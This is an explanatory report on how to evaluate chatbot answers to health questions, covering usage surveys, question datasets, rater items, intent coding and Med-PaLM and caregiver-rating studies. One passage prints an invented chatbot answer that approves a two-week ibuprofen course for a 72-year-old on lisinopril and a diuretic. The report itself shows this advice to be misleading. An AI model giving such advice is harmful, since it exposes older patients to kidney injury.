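# Measuring whether chatbot answers to patients' health questions meet their intent and help them

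## What patient ratings of chatbot answers can and cannot show

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about their health. These chatbots are built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to whatever a person types. One common way to evaluate the replies is to ask patients, or other people without medical training, whether each reply addresses what the person wanted to know and whether it is useful. These ratings are fairly inexpensive to collect and easy to report, but they measure less than a phrase like "patients found the answers helpful" suggests.

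### Who asks, and what they ask with

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of adults use one to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to get information about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over, who are likely to take the most medicines.

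The share of adults who turn to AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation. In a late 2025 survey by the nonprofit West Health and Gallup, 46% of people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days had asked about the side effects of medicines. The companies' own counts are larger and harder to interpret. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that over 230 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, and by July 2026 it put the number at more than 300 million. Microsoft counts questions instead of people. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) report over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products.

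Ordinarily a chatbot can use only what the person types. Big technology companies have been changing that since late 2025. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, April 2026) described five consumer products that can also draw on a person's medical records: Verily Me, Amazon's One Medical Health AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health. Verily adds review by licensed clinicians.

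OpenAI expanded the product on July 23, 2026, when it began rolling out Health in ChatGPT to logged-in US adults, including those on the free plan. Users can connect Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, and accounts with One Medical or the testing company Function Health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). With the user's permission, ChatGPT can then use their medicines, lab results and recent visits in any conversation. The January version kept this information in a separate space, and more than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside it. OpenAI advises users to check what they have connected, because a medicine can stay on the list after they stop taking it.

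For an evaluator, the main consequence is that the questions change. A chatbot with someone's medication list can plausibly answer "should I take this?" as well as "what is this?". But many people will keep asking without sharing the list. In the Pew survey, 26% of those who use chatbots for health were not too or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one.

### Opinion, correctness and consequence

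Intent fulfilment is a rater's judgement of whether an answer addresses what the person asking wanted to know. Perceived helpfulness is a rater's judgement that an answer is useful, for example because it lets the reader draw a conclusion or makes the next step clear. Both ratings are opinions about a text, which is why helpfulness is called "perceived". Google researchers asked lay people very similar questions when they tested Med-PaLM, an early medical language model.

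It matters who rates the answers. A lay rater is a person without medical training, who may or may not have the condition in question. A patient rater is a lay rater who has the condition or care need that the question concerns. A clinician rater is a doctor or other health professional who scores answers for accuracy, omissions and possible harm. A study that compares chatbots with people needs blinding, which means hiding from the raters whether a chatbot or a person wrote each answer. Some studies also use an automated grader, a language model that does part of the scoring in place of human raters.

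Scores from lay raters measure what readers think of an answer. The Pew survey is a crude national version of this. In it, 47% of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. Nobody checked the answers these people had received. The survey put the question only to users, so the figures may also leave out people who gave up on chatbots after a bad experience.

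Clinicians should judge whether an answer is correct and safe. OpenAI's published measures rely mostly on this kind of judgment. The company works with hundreds of physicians to write realistic scenarios and rubrics that list what a strong response should do, covering accuracy, safety, completeness and when to send someone to a doctor. A model can do well on such a rubric even if no patient has read its answers.

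Researchers can also measure what readers understand or do after reading an answer. They can ask people to explain the answer in their own words, ask what they would do next, or follow them to see what they did. This takes more effort than collecting scores, but neither the Pew percentages nor the physicians' rubrics can replace it.

### Two questions about ibuprofen

The running example is a pair of invented questions. The first is "What are the side effects of ibuprofen?" The second comes from a 72-year-old woman who takes the blood pressure medicine lisinopril and a diuretic, which makes the body shed water and salt. Her knee hurts, and she asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen for two weeks.

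The side-effects question is a general information question, meaning that its correct answer does not depend on who is asking. The NHS page *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* more or less supplies that answer. Common side effects of the tablets include indigestion, nausea, headache, dizziness and a rash. Rare but serious ones include stomach ulcers or bleeding, allergic reactions and kidney problems. A rater with that page open could mark a chatbot's answer in a couple of minutes.

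The knee question is an individual treatment question, meaning one about what a particular person should do given their history, medicines or test results. In this case, the answer depends on the medicines. Kidneys filter blood under pressure. When blood flow is low, they keep the pressure up by widening the small vessel that leads into each filter and narrowing the one that leads out. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and NSAIDs block the chemicals that widen the inward vessel. Lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, prevents the outward vessel from narrowing. The diuretic can reduce the volume of fluid in circulation, and the kidneys most need both adjustments when that volume is low. Doctors call this combination the "triple whammy". *NSAIDs and Acute Kidney Injury* (2013), published by New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, lists the combination and age over 65 as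 risk factors for acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function.

The prescribing information for lisinopril, reproduced in the drug database DrugCentral, contains a warning that fits her almost exactly. In patients who are elderly or on diuretics, taking an NSAID with lisinopril may worsen kidney function and may lead to acute kidney failure, which is usually reversible. Patients can find similar information in Healthify's *Risks associated with taking NSAIDs*, a page for the New Zealand public, which lists being 60 or older, taking ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril, and taking diuretics among the factors that make kidney problems more likely.

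In *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025) used Japanese insurance claims to follow 41,904 people, with a median age of 78, who added an NSAID to a diuretic and a drug from lisinopril's broader family. Acute kidney injury occurred at a rate of 20.0 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 9.6 among people on the two drugs alone. Taken at face value, those rates mean roughly one extra case for every 2,500 people over two weeks. This estimate is rough because claims data miss some cases, and people who need a painkiller may differ from people who don't. None of the 262 people in the cohort who took ibuprofen had a recorded injury, but a group that small, followed so briefly, was unlikely to show one.

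A later study, *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026), compared periods on and off the drugs within the same 92,880 patients. The risk came mainly from the diuretic and the NSAID together, and adding a drug of lisinopril's family made no significant difference (a rate ratio of 1.01). Among people already taking the other two drugs, a loop diuretic, the strongest type, was associated with a rate of kidney injury 13.6 times higher, and a thiazide, a milder type, with one 1.38 times higher. Some of that gap may reflect how ill people are when doctors prescribe loop diuretics. Still, a careful reply to the woman with the sore knee might well start with a question about which diuretic she takes.

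A good answer would also need to address the plan to take ibuprofen for two weeks. The NHS limit for ibuprofen tablets is 10 days unless a doctor advises otherwise, and that limit is for people with healthy kidneys who take no other medicines. So a good answer would say something like the patient shouldn't take it without first checking with a pharmacist or doctor, because of their other medicines and their age, and should ask whether paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) would suit them in the meantime.

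### An answer that people would like

Suppose the chatbot produces this instead:

> Yes, a two-week course of ibuprofen is a reasonable way to settle knee pain. You can take 200 to 400 mg with food up to three times a day, using the lowest dose that helps. The most common side effects are indigestion and nausea. Resting the knee, using an ice pack and doing gentle thigh exercises will also help. A doctor should check the knee if it becomes hot or swollen, or if the pain hasn't improved after two weeks.

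A lay rater has good reason to score this answer highly. She asked whether two weeks was all right, and the first sentence replies directly. The answer also gives the dose and the next step, and its tone is kind without being vague. She might well rate it higher on intent fulfilment and perceived helpfulness than the good answer sketched above, which tells her to ask someone else.

The answer is still misleading, meaning that its errors, omissions or unwarranted confidence are likely to leave a lay reader with a false belief or an unsafe plan. It does not cover her kidneys or her other medicines, and the course it endorses is four days longer than the NHS limit. A clinician rater who read the question carefully should catch both problems.

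Lay raters can notice that the warning is missing only if they already know about it, and a person who knew about it would have had less need to ask. Patient raters may do somewhat better, because a pharmacist may once have told them to avoid ibuprofen, but that depends on luck. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can spot errors. Experiments have found that lay readers often miss errors in medical answers, yet in the KFF poll, 56% of adults, and 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly, were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot.

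Clinicians' approval also has limits, because it doesn't show that a patient would understand the answer. A rater checking for accuracy would approve the lisinopril warning if it were pasted in as a reply. But the warning refers to "volume-depleted" patients and "coadministration", and a woman with a sore knee might not realise that it applies to her. Clinicians may also disagree with one another, which a single "safe" or "unsafe" score hides. Given an extra risk of about one in 2,500, one doctor might allow a few days of ibuprofen with a blood test and plenty of fluids, while another would rule it out.

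An answer that satisfies both clinicians and lay raters can still fail the patient. Suppose it opens with a friendly account of how well ibuprofen works for knees and leaves the kidney warning until the fifth paragraph. Clinicians record that the warning is there and lay raters like the tone, but the patient stops reading at the dose. A patient can also do well despite a bad answer. If she takes it to a pharmacist who asks what else she is taking, she may go home with paracetamol instead. Even if everyone in a trial of 200 people like her took the ibuprofen, the trial would most likely record no extra kidney injuries. A study of this size therefore has to measure what people understood and planned to do, and cannot rely on counting injuries.

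Lay ratings are still useful because lay raters can report directly whether an answer dealt with the worry that prompted the question and whether a person without training could act on it. Clinicians are poorly placed to judge either. A low score is informative because an answer has failed if most readers can't find a reply to their question in it, however accurate it is. A high score shows that the answer met this requirement, but not whether it is safe.

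Anyone planning a study should therefore first decide whether to measure opinion, correctness, consequences or a mix of these. The next step is to choose the health questions, the wording of the rating items, who the raters will be, how many to use and how to blind them. The evaluator then has to decide how to compare general with individual questions, how to check highly rated answers for misleading content, whether to test single answers or whole conversations and daily use, and whether an automated grader can do any of the scoring. The last decision is how much to claim from the results.

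## Choosing the health questions to test

The mix of questions in a study limits what its ratings can show, because a chatbot that correctly lists the side effects of ibuprofen may still give bad advice to a woman with a sore knee. Researchers mostly take their questions from popular web searches, letters to a medical library, public forums, and patients' messages to their doctors, or have clinicians make them up. Sources that reveal more about the person asking tend to be harder to obtain and share.

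### Where the questions come from

Search queries are the easiest questions to get. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, built HealthSearchQA from a list of conditions and symptoms by collecting the common questions that a search engine displays to anyone who enters those terms. Their first version had 3,375 questions, and the journal version, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, has 3,173. Typical questions are "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" and "Is blood in phlegm serious?" The set covers common worries and doesn't compromise anyone's privacy, because everyone sees the same suggestions. But no question can be traced to an identifiable person, so nobody can find out whether the person worried about phlegm smokes, or how much blood there was.

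The US National Library of Medicine receives over 10,000 health questions a year from the public. In *Overview of the Medical Question Answering Task at TREC 2017 LiveQA*, Ben Abacha, Agichtein and colleagues released 104 of these as test questions for LiveQA, a 2017 contest between question-answering systems. They also released 634 question-answer pairs for training, which come from 446 questions because some questions have several parts. One person in the test set asks whether the drug Kapvay contains sulfites, sulfates or sulfa, and adds "I am allergic." Another is 25, has had the eye disease retinitis pigmentosa for three years and wants to hear about stem cells. The messages keep people's misspellings, background details and additional questions, but they exclude people who wouldn't think to write to a library. They also carry some privacy risk, because a message with the name removed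 can still include the person's age, rare disease and personal history.

MedicationQA, from the same library, has 674 anonymised questions that people sent to the library's public website, MedlinePlus. Examples include "how to come off citalopram?" and "does benazepril aggravate hepatitis?" The questions average about seven words, so they reveal little about the people asking. In *Bridging the Gap between Consumers’ Medication Questions and Trusted Answers*, Ben Abacha, Mrabet and colleagues kept only questions that named a drug and that they could understand and probably answer. That makes the set easier to mark, but it removes some of the questions where a chatbot would most need to ask what the person meant.

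Forum posts are much longer. The median post in MedRedQA, a dataset from public forums where doctors reply, has 150 words, and 40% of the posts mention medicines. Forum posts capture a whole story in the patient's own words, but only from people willing to tell it in public. The posters wanted help and did not volunteer for research, and searching for a distinctive sentence can lead back to its author. The legal position can also be unclear. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) sampled 9,500 patient queries from two online doctor services, HealthCareMagic and iCliniq. According to the paper, the ethics board exempted the study from review because the data were public and anonymised, but the datasets carry no explicit licence.

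Patients' messages to their own doctors are probably the best source of individual treatment questions, but they also raise the most privacy concerns. A patient can write "the new tablets are making me dizzy" because the doctor knows which tablets. A chatbot or a rater would need the medical record to make much sense of the message, and using the record requires consent or an ethics board's approval, careful removal of identifying details, and secure storage. These messages also leave out people who have no regular doctor and questions that people are too embarrassed to ask their doctor.

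*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) bases its questions on common patterns from use of Google's Gemini app, such as "Is it safe to take MEDICATION with my CONDITION?" A model filled in the blanks from individual health records, and the researchers rejected questions that didn't fit the patient's history. With this method, nobody has to publish a real message, but someone still has to handle the records, and the wording comes from a template.

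Clinicians can write the dangerous case on purpose, with a known right answer and no privacy cost. The trouble is that clinicians know which details matter. A doctor inventing the knee question would include the diuretic, while a real patient might not mention it. Invented patients also can't show how often real questions go wrong, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*

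They instead paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories. A script on each person's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. This yielded 15,555 real health conversations, all given with consent. Test data available to outside researchers can hardly get closer to real chatbot use, but the donors were crowdworkers willing to hand over their histories, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young and male. Researchers studying older people who take several medicines would need to recruit their own donors.

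### What the public datasets contain

A study that takes its questions from an existing dataset inherits that dataset's gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps in six public datasets. The researchers, all at Apple, recorded each query's context (such as the person's age group, any test results and the number of turns), topic and intent in a 16-field "Query Profile". They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tag four of the datasets and fixed rules to tag the two made from Fitbit case studies. After they removed 1,327 queries that seemed to come from health professionals, 18,707 remained.

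| Dataset | Queries | Median words | About the asker's own health | With lab results | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA (search suggestions) | 3,173 | 7 | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MashQA (short web questions) | 3,490 | 8 | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| MedRedQA (forum posts) | 5,081 | 150 | 85.2% | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| HealthBench (OpenAI's simulated chats) | 3,692 | 16 | 60.9% | 2.2% | 40.6% |
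| Fitbit sleep cases | 1,521 | 659 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fitbit fitness cases | 1,750 | 414 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 18,707 | | 55.0% | 5.2% | 8.1% |

The nine intent categories are learning about health topics (29.3% of queries), checking symptoms (24.2%), asking about wellness and lifestyle (20.8%), asking about medications (9.0%), managing a condition (5.5%), interpreting test results (4.8%), asking about prevention and screening (2.7%), navigating the healthcare system (2.1%) and finding medical research (1.1%). The other 0.5% of queries were unrelated to health.

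The synthetic Fitbit cases inflate the totals. More than half of all queries concern the asker's own health, but the share falls to 45% without the Fitbit cases, which all count as personal. Objective data, such as a diagnosis, a medicine or a test result, appears in 42% of all queries and in 30% without the Fitbit cases. Nearly four in five of those remaining queries are forum posts.

Lab results and conversations are also mostly in different datasets. MedRedQA has 92% of the queries with lab results but almost no conversations, while HealthBench has nearly all the conversations but only 82 queries with lab results. So at most 91 of the 18,707 queries could involve a patient discussing a lab result over several turns. Queries like the one from the woman with the sore knee are also rare. Only 154 queries are mainly about drug interactions, one of them in HealthSearchQA, and outside the Fitbit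 cases only 202 queries concern someone over 65.

These counts limit what a study can claim. High ratings on HealthSearchQA can show that lay raters found the answers to common general questions helpful, but not that patients found the answers to their own questions helpful, because hardly any of the test questions came from patients. For its detailed human evaluation of Med-PaLM, the Google team drew 100 of the 140 questions from HealthSearchQA and 20 each from LiveQA and MedicationQA. Rajkomar and colleagues measured what the datasets contain and had no data on how chatbots perform, so their counts don't show whether chatbots do worse on the missing questions.

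Their comparison of the datasets with visits to US doctors is debatable, because people may well ask chatbots different things from what they take to a doctor. Chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of those visits, while 5.5% of queries are about managing a condition. In the donated ChatGPT histories, general health information was the most common intent in all four countries, at 28% to 49% of health conversations. By that measure, the public datasets do not have too many general questions, but they are short of personal questions that come with the medicines, results and follow-ups that the answer depends on.

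The right mix of questions also varies with the service. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) classified 1,192 messages that patients sent to a chatbot in a healthcare experiment, and two-thirds were mainly about symptoms. In the experiment, 81.5% of conversations had a single turn, so a test made up mostly of single questions would have matched them fairly well. An evaluator should, if possible, get a sample of the questions people ask the chatbot being tested and publish a profile of the test questions next to it.

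### Guessing what the asker wanted

Intent fulfilment assumes that the rater knows what the asker wanted. A rater who gets the question from a dataset has to guess, so Singhal and colleagues described their lay raters as judging the "perceived intent" of each question.

MedicationQA includes questions whose intent is hard to judge. "What does prednisone do to the body?" could be about side effects or about how the drug works. "How much gravol to kill you?" is a harder case. Ben Abacha and colleagues treat it as an indirect way of asking for the toxic dose of Gravol, an anti-nausea medicine. The asker might be a parent who has just found an open packet, or someone thinking about suicide. A rater who assumes the asker is a parent may consider a crisis line irrelevant, but one who assumes the asker is suicidal should be alarmed by an answer that gives only the dose.

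One LiveQA question comes from someone who pricked a finger on a needle just after using it to give insulin to an uncle with cancer. The person asks in the subject line whether cancer can spread through blood, and ends the message by asking whether there is "a problem for me". The reference answer is that healthy people can't catch cancer. It doesn't mention hepatitis or HIV, which a used needle can transmit. Whether it meets the person's intent depends on which of the two questions the rater judges it against.

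Research on web search suggests how much these guesses matter. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), annotators wrote their own descriptions of what a searcher wanted before judging texts. For one query, two annotators wrote different but equally valid descriptions, and because one description was stricter, that annotator rejected nearly every text. *Understanding the User* (2024) found two or more distinct intents in 26 of 118 queries. When annotators could add intents, the list grew from 69 to 171, and the researchers had to merge some to shorten it. A long health message probably contains more clues to the patient's intent than a search query does, but a seven-word question about a drug contains no more.

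The best remedy is to ask people what they wanted to know. In *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* (2017), the same annotators classified intents from people's survey answers and from search logs. Their agreement was substantial when they used the survey answers and at best moderate when they used the logs. Asking works well if participants bring their own questions and the researcher asks straight away, but it is impossible with an old dataset. People also know only what they wanted, which may be less than they needed. The woman with the sore knee would say she wanted to know whether two weeks was all right, but she would not mention wanting a kidney warning.

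Another remedy is to attach a stated goal to each question, such as "wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe with her other tablets", so that all the raters judge the answer against the same goal. But if the goal is wrong, they will all make the same mistake, and their agreement will hide it. In LiveQA, which did something similar, assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, paraphrased each question before judging the systems' answers. They had read the reference answer first, though, which could easily have steered the paraphrase. NIST's *TREC 2017 Live QA Track Data* (2018) includes the paraphrases, so other researchers can check for this. It would be safer to write the goal before anyone has seen an answer.

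There is also a case for leaving out the user's goal. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian search dataset, did so because a real search system doesn't see the goal either, even though this meant more disagreement among annotators. A chatbot may not see the goal either, but it can ask about it, so raters should give credit to an answer that asks a sensible question back.

The third remedy is to have several people code the intent independently, which at least shows which questions are ambiguous. In *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For* (2022), two annotators agreed on 66% of search sessions and the researchers discarded the rest. If a health study discarded a third of its questions this way, its findings would apply only to people who express themselves clearly. In *ORCAS-I* (2022), two specialists coded 1,000 queries with good agreement and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

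For archived questions, it seems best to have three people independently write down the patient's goal. If they agree, raters score the answer against that goal. If they disagree, raters score the answer separately against each goal, so an answer that covers both the side effects of prednisone and how it works gets credit for both.

### Coding general and individual questions

Whatever the source, the evaluator needs to know which questions are general and which are individual before comparing scores. Pronouns and topics are poor guides, so two coders should work through the same steps for every message:

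1. Read everything that the chatbot will see, including the subject line, earlier turns and any connected records, but no answers.
2. Split a message that asks several things into separate questions.
3. Decide whether a correct answer would change with the history, medicines or test results of the person it is for. If not, code a general information question.
4. If it would change, look for a particular person in the text, who may be the asker or someone they look after. If there is none, code "unclear".
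5. If there is one, decide whether the question is about what that person should do. If so, code an individual treatment question. If not, code "other personal".

The last code is for questions such as what a blood result means. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) describes a working system that similarly uses separate codes for looking up a person's own result, explaining a reference range and answering a general medical question.

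When a message contains several kinds of question and a study needs one code per message, any individual treatment question should decide the code, because a wrong answer to it can do the most harm. *Directional AI Advice* gave each message one primary intent and any number of secondary ones. That works for describing what people ask, but a message with four lines about back pain that ends with "can I double the dose?" could easily be coded as a symptom inquiry. Unclear questions should stay in the study, with their scores reported separately.

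Here are the steps applied to six questions. The second, third and fourth are from MedicationQA, with their original spelling, and the others are invented.

| Question | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What are the side effects of ibuprofen? | General information | The list is the same for everyone |
| what color is 30mg prednisone? | General information | The answer may depend on the manufacturer, but not on the patient |
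| if i am allergic to sufa can i take glipizide? | Individual treatment | One person's allergy bears on whether to take a drug |
| how to come off citalopram? | Unclear | A safe plan depends on the dose and on how long the person has taken it, but the text mentions no one |
| My creatinine went from 0.9 to 1.3. What does that mean? | Other personal | It depends on the person's history but doesn't ask what to do |
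| What does lisinopril do, and should I skip it before my operation? | General, then individual treatment | The message as a whole counts as individual |

The glipizide question is the one on which coders are most likely to split, since someone could read it as a general question about sulfa allergy. Such cases are the reason for measuring agreement. The coders should practise on about 20 questions from outside the study, then code at least 100 of the real ones without conferring. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

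κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used kappa to compare a model's intent codes with those of one of the researchers on 100 messages. The two agreed on 82%, and chance alone would have produced 17%, so kappa was (0.82 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.78. Chance produces much more agreement when only two codes are common. If both coders call 90% of questions general, they will agree on 82% by chance, and an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. A study should report both observed agreement and kappa, calculated before the coders discuss their answers. If kappa is below about 0.6, it is better to rewrite the rules and code a fresh sample than to discuss each case until the coders agree.

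Coders will probably need the most practice with the "unclear" code. Rajkomar and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's tags on HealthBench with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The two models agreed on whether a query was personal 95.3% of the time (kappa 0.91). They agreed on whether it needed clarification 92.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.17, barely better than chance. Two physicians found 97% of GPT-5.2's tags for risk, intent and topic reasonable, but this check did not cover the clarification tag, and judging whether a tag is reasonable is easier than coding from scratch.

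When the model made mistakes in the donated conversations, it typically chose general health information where the human coder chose something more specific. If this puts personal questions in the general group, the two groups become more alike, and a real difference between their scores looks smaller.

Even careful coders can be misled by a question's text, because people often phrase a personal worry as a general question. For example, "Is running good for you?" may be an individual question if the user told the same chatbot about a heart condition last week. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, score ChatGPT's answers for safety twice, first alone and then with what the user had disclosed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk the first time were rated high-risk the second time, and ratings changed most for fitness questions.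 The exact share may not apply to other people, because the scores come from a model and cover only users who had disclosed something relevant. Still, the coders need to see any history or records that the chatbot can use.

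## Wording the questions put to raters

The wording of the questions put to raters can change the result a great deal. Google researchers have published two helpfulness scores, 80% and 17%, from lay raters judging Med-PaLM's answers to the same 140 test questions.

### Google's two lay items

In 2022, Singhal and colleagues compared answers from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians. Flan-PaLM was a general language model trained to follow instructions, and Med-PaLM was the same model after a little extra tuning on medical examples that clinicians had helped prepare. Five people in India with no medical background rated the answers to the 140 questions, most of which were search suggestions. Each answer had only one rater.

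The raters had two items to complete. The first was "How well does the answer address the intent of the question?" The second was "How helpful is this answer to the user?", with a note that a helpful answer might enable the user to draw a conclusion or clarify the next steps. Singhal and colleagues published the final results in *Nature* in 2023. They reported intent in two categories and helpfulness in three:

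| Lay raters' judgement | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the intent | 90.8% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Helpful | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |
| Somewhat helpful | 26.4% | 16.1% | 7.0% |
| Not helpful | 13.0% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The two items measure different things, since an answer can address the question without helping the reader understand what to do. At least 30% of Flan-PaLM's answers addressed the question without being fully helpful, compared with at least about 5% of the clinicians' answers.

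Some of the gap comes from the rating categories. If "somewhat helpful" counts as helpful, the three scores become 87%, 96% and 98%, much closer to the intent scores, and the clinicians' lead over Flan-PaLM falls from 30.5 points to 11.1. So the helpfulness item separated the sources mostly through its middle category. The intent item began with "how well", but its results had no middle category, so an answer that dealt with half the question had to count as a success or a failure. The 11.1-point lead is still about twice the clinicians' lead on intent, so the categories don't explain the whole gap.

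The question about intent separates systems poorly because nearly every answer passes. Flan-PaLM passed 90.8% of the time, so even a perfect system could beat it by only 9.2 points. The clinicians beat it by 5.1 points, or about seven answers out of 140. They beat Med-PaLM by two answers, which is well within the margin of error. The clinicians failed on about six questions, and with one rating per answer, nobody can tell whether the clinician or the rater misread the question.

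How well an intent item separates good answers from bad ones also depends on the patient's question. Almost any paragraph about atrial fibrillation will seem to address "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" A long message with three worries in it gives a chatbot more chances to fail. An intent item is therefore most useful as a minimum requirement, to catch answers that miss the point. An evaluator who wants to rank good systems with it needs harder questions and a category for partial answers.

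The extra tuning raised the share of answers that lay raters found helpful by about 20 points, but clinicians' ratings did not improve on every measure. Clinicians found important omissions in 15.3% of answers after the tuning, down from 47.6%. However, they found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, compared with 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's and 1.4% of those written by clinicians. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning taught the model to write in more detail, so it leaves out less but has more chances to make mistakes. Lay raters seem to have given higher scores for the added detail.

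The items had also received little testing. Singhal and colleagues developed the clinicians' items through focus groups and interviews, and had three clinicians try them on 25 answers from each dataset. They describe no similar process for the two lay items. They called the whole framework a pilot, and proposed checking whether ratings of helpfulness depend on how easy an answer is to understand and act on.

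### How 80% became 17%

The lower score comes from Google's test of its next model, Med-PaLM 2. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) reported that 89.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers "directly" addressed the intent of the question, compared with 73.6% of Med-PaLM's, and that 64.3% were "extremely helpful", compared with 17.1%. The journal version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), repeats the conclusion that lay people found the new model's answers more helpful and relevant (P ≤ 0.002 for both).

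Med-PaLM had scored 94.4% and 80.3% on those two qualities in the first study. Singhal and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they say they took Med-PaLM's ratings on these questions from the earlier study. If that includes the lay ratings, then the raters' opinions didn't change, and the researchers only set a higher cutoff on a scale that had more options than they first reported. Otherwise, new raters or new wording could explain some of the drop. Either way, anyone who compared Med-PaLM 2's 64.3% with the clinicians' 91.1% from the first study would be wrong to conclude that the new model was far less helpful than a clinician. The lay results for Med-PaLM 2 don't include any clinicians' answers, so they don't show how the two compare.

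The comparison between the two models is sounder, but their answers also differed in length. The median was 794 characters for Med-PaLM 2, 565.5 for Med-PaLM and 337.5 for physicians. Asked for the best cure for typhoid, Med-PaLM wrote one sentence naming three antibiotics. Med-PaLM 2 added that the choice depends on things like age and pregnancy, that patients may need rest and fluids, and that they should finish the course. Both answers address the question, and the second is more useful mainly because it is longer.

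Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that answer length may have improved the ratings. Length can't explain all the differences in ratings, because clinicians got the best helpfulness scores in the first study, probably with the shortest answers. An evaluator should report answer lengths next to the scores and check whether the better system still scores higher among answers of similar length.

### What moved caregivers' satisfaction

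A single helpfulness item can't show why raters preferred one answer to another. To try to find out why, Huang, in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (2026), had people rate several qualities of an answer along with their overall satisfaction. The participants were 191 people in the US who were a child's main caregiver and had looked for medical information online. Doctors at Children's Hospital Los Angeles checked 40 questions about common childhood infections, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each one in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver read two answers to each of three questions, which gave 1,146 ratings.

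Huang started with more than 20 qualities from earlier research. Huang first dropped those that need medical training to judge, such as possible harm, and those that can't be judged from one session, such as consistency. In a pilot with 40 caregivers, some of the remaining qualities overlapped. For example, scores for trust rose and fell with scores for credibility, so Huang merged the two. This left eight qualities, and caregivers scored each on a five-point scale.

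Huang then fitted a cumulative link mixed model, a kind of regression for ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between the steps. For each level k of the satisfaction scale, it estimates:

log odds (satisfaction above k) = b₁ × accuracy + … + b₈ × usefulness + rater + question + answer − threshold for k

The rater, question and answer terms allow for generous raters, questions that attract higher scores, and differences between answers that the eight qualities don't cover. Raising e to the power of each b gives an odds ratio, which was 2.53 for usefulness. So if a caregiver had an even chance of giving the top satisfaction score, one more point for usefulness would go with odds of 2.53 to 1, or a chance of about 72%.

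| Quality | What caregivers scored | Importance before seeing answers | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Help in answering the question, such as next steps or urgency | Middle | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) |
| Thoroughness | Level of detail and depth | Middle | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) |
| Accuracy | Whether the answer seems correct | High | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) |
| Readability and style | Tone, structure and formatting | Low | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) |
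| Credibility | Whether the answer seems believable | High | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Empathy and warmth | Care shown in the answer | Low | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) |
| Clarity | Ease of understanding | Middle | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) |
| Comprehensiveness | Range of points covered | Middle | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) |

Before they saw any answers, caregivers said that accuracy and credibility mattered most, and nearly half gave empathy a low rating. But their satisfaction was more closely related to usefulness and thoroughness, and it was related to empathy about as strongly as to credibility. Asking people what they want from a chatbot is therefore a poor way to decide how to weight each item, and asking experts has the same weakness. In *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots*, Gu had 20 experts select and weight 17 indicators. They gave human-likeness more weight than responsiveness,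 whereas 18 of Huang's caregivers objected to any show of empathy from an AI.

A caregiver who likes an answer will tend to rate it higher on everything, so the odds ratios show which opinions go together and can't prove that adding a next step would make people more satisfied. "Accuracy" here means that an answer looked right to a parent. The contrast between thoroughness and comprehensiveness may also be partly an artifact of the model, because the two words are close in meaning, and when two scores overlap, a regression can attribute most of their shared association with satisfaction to one of them.

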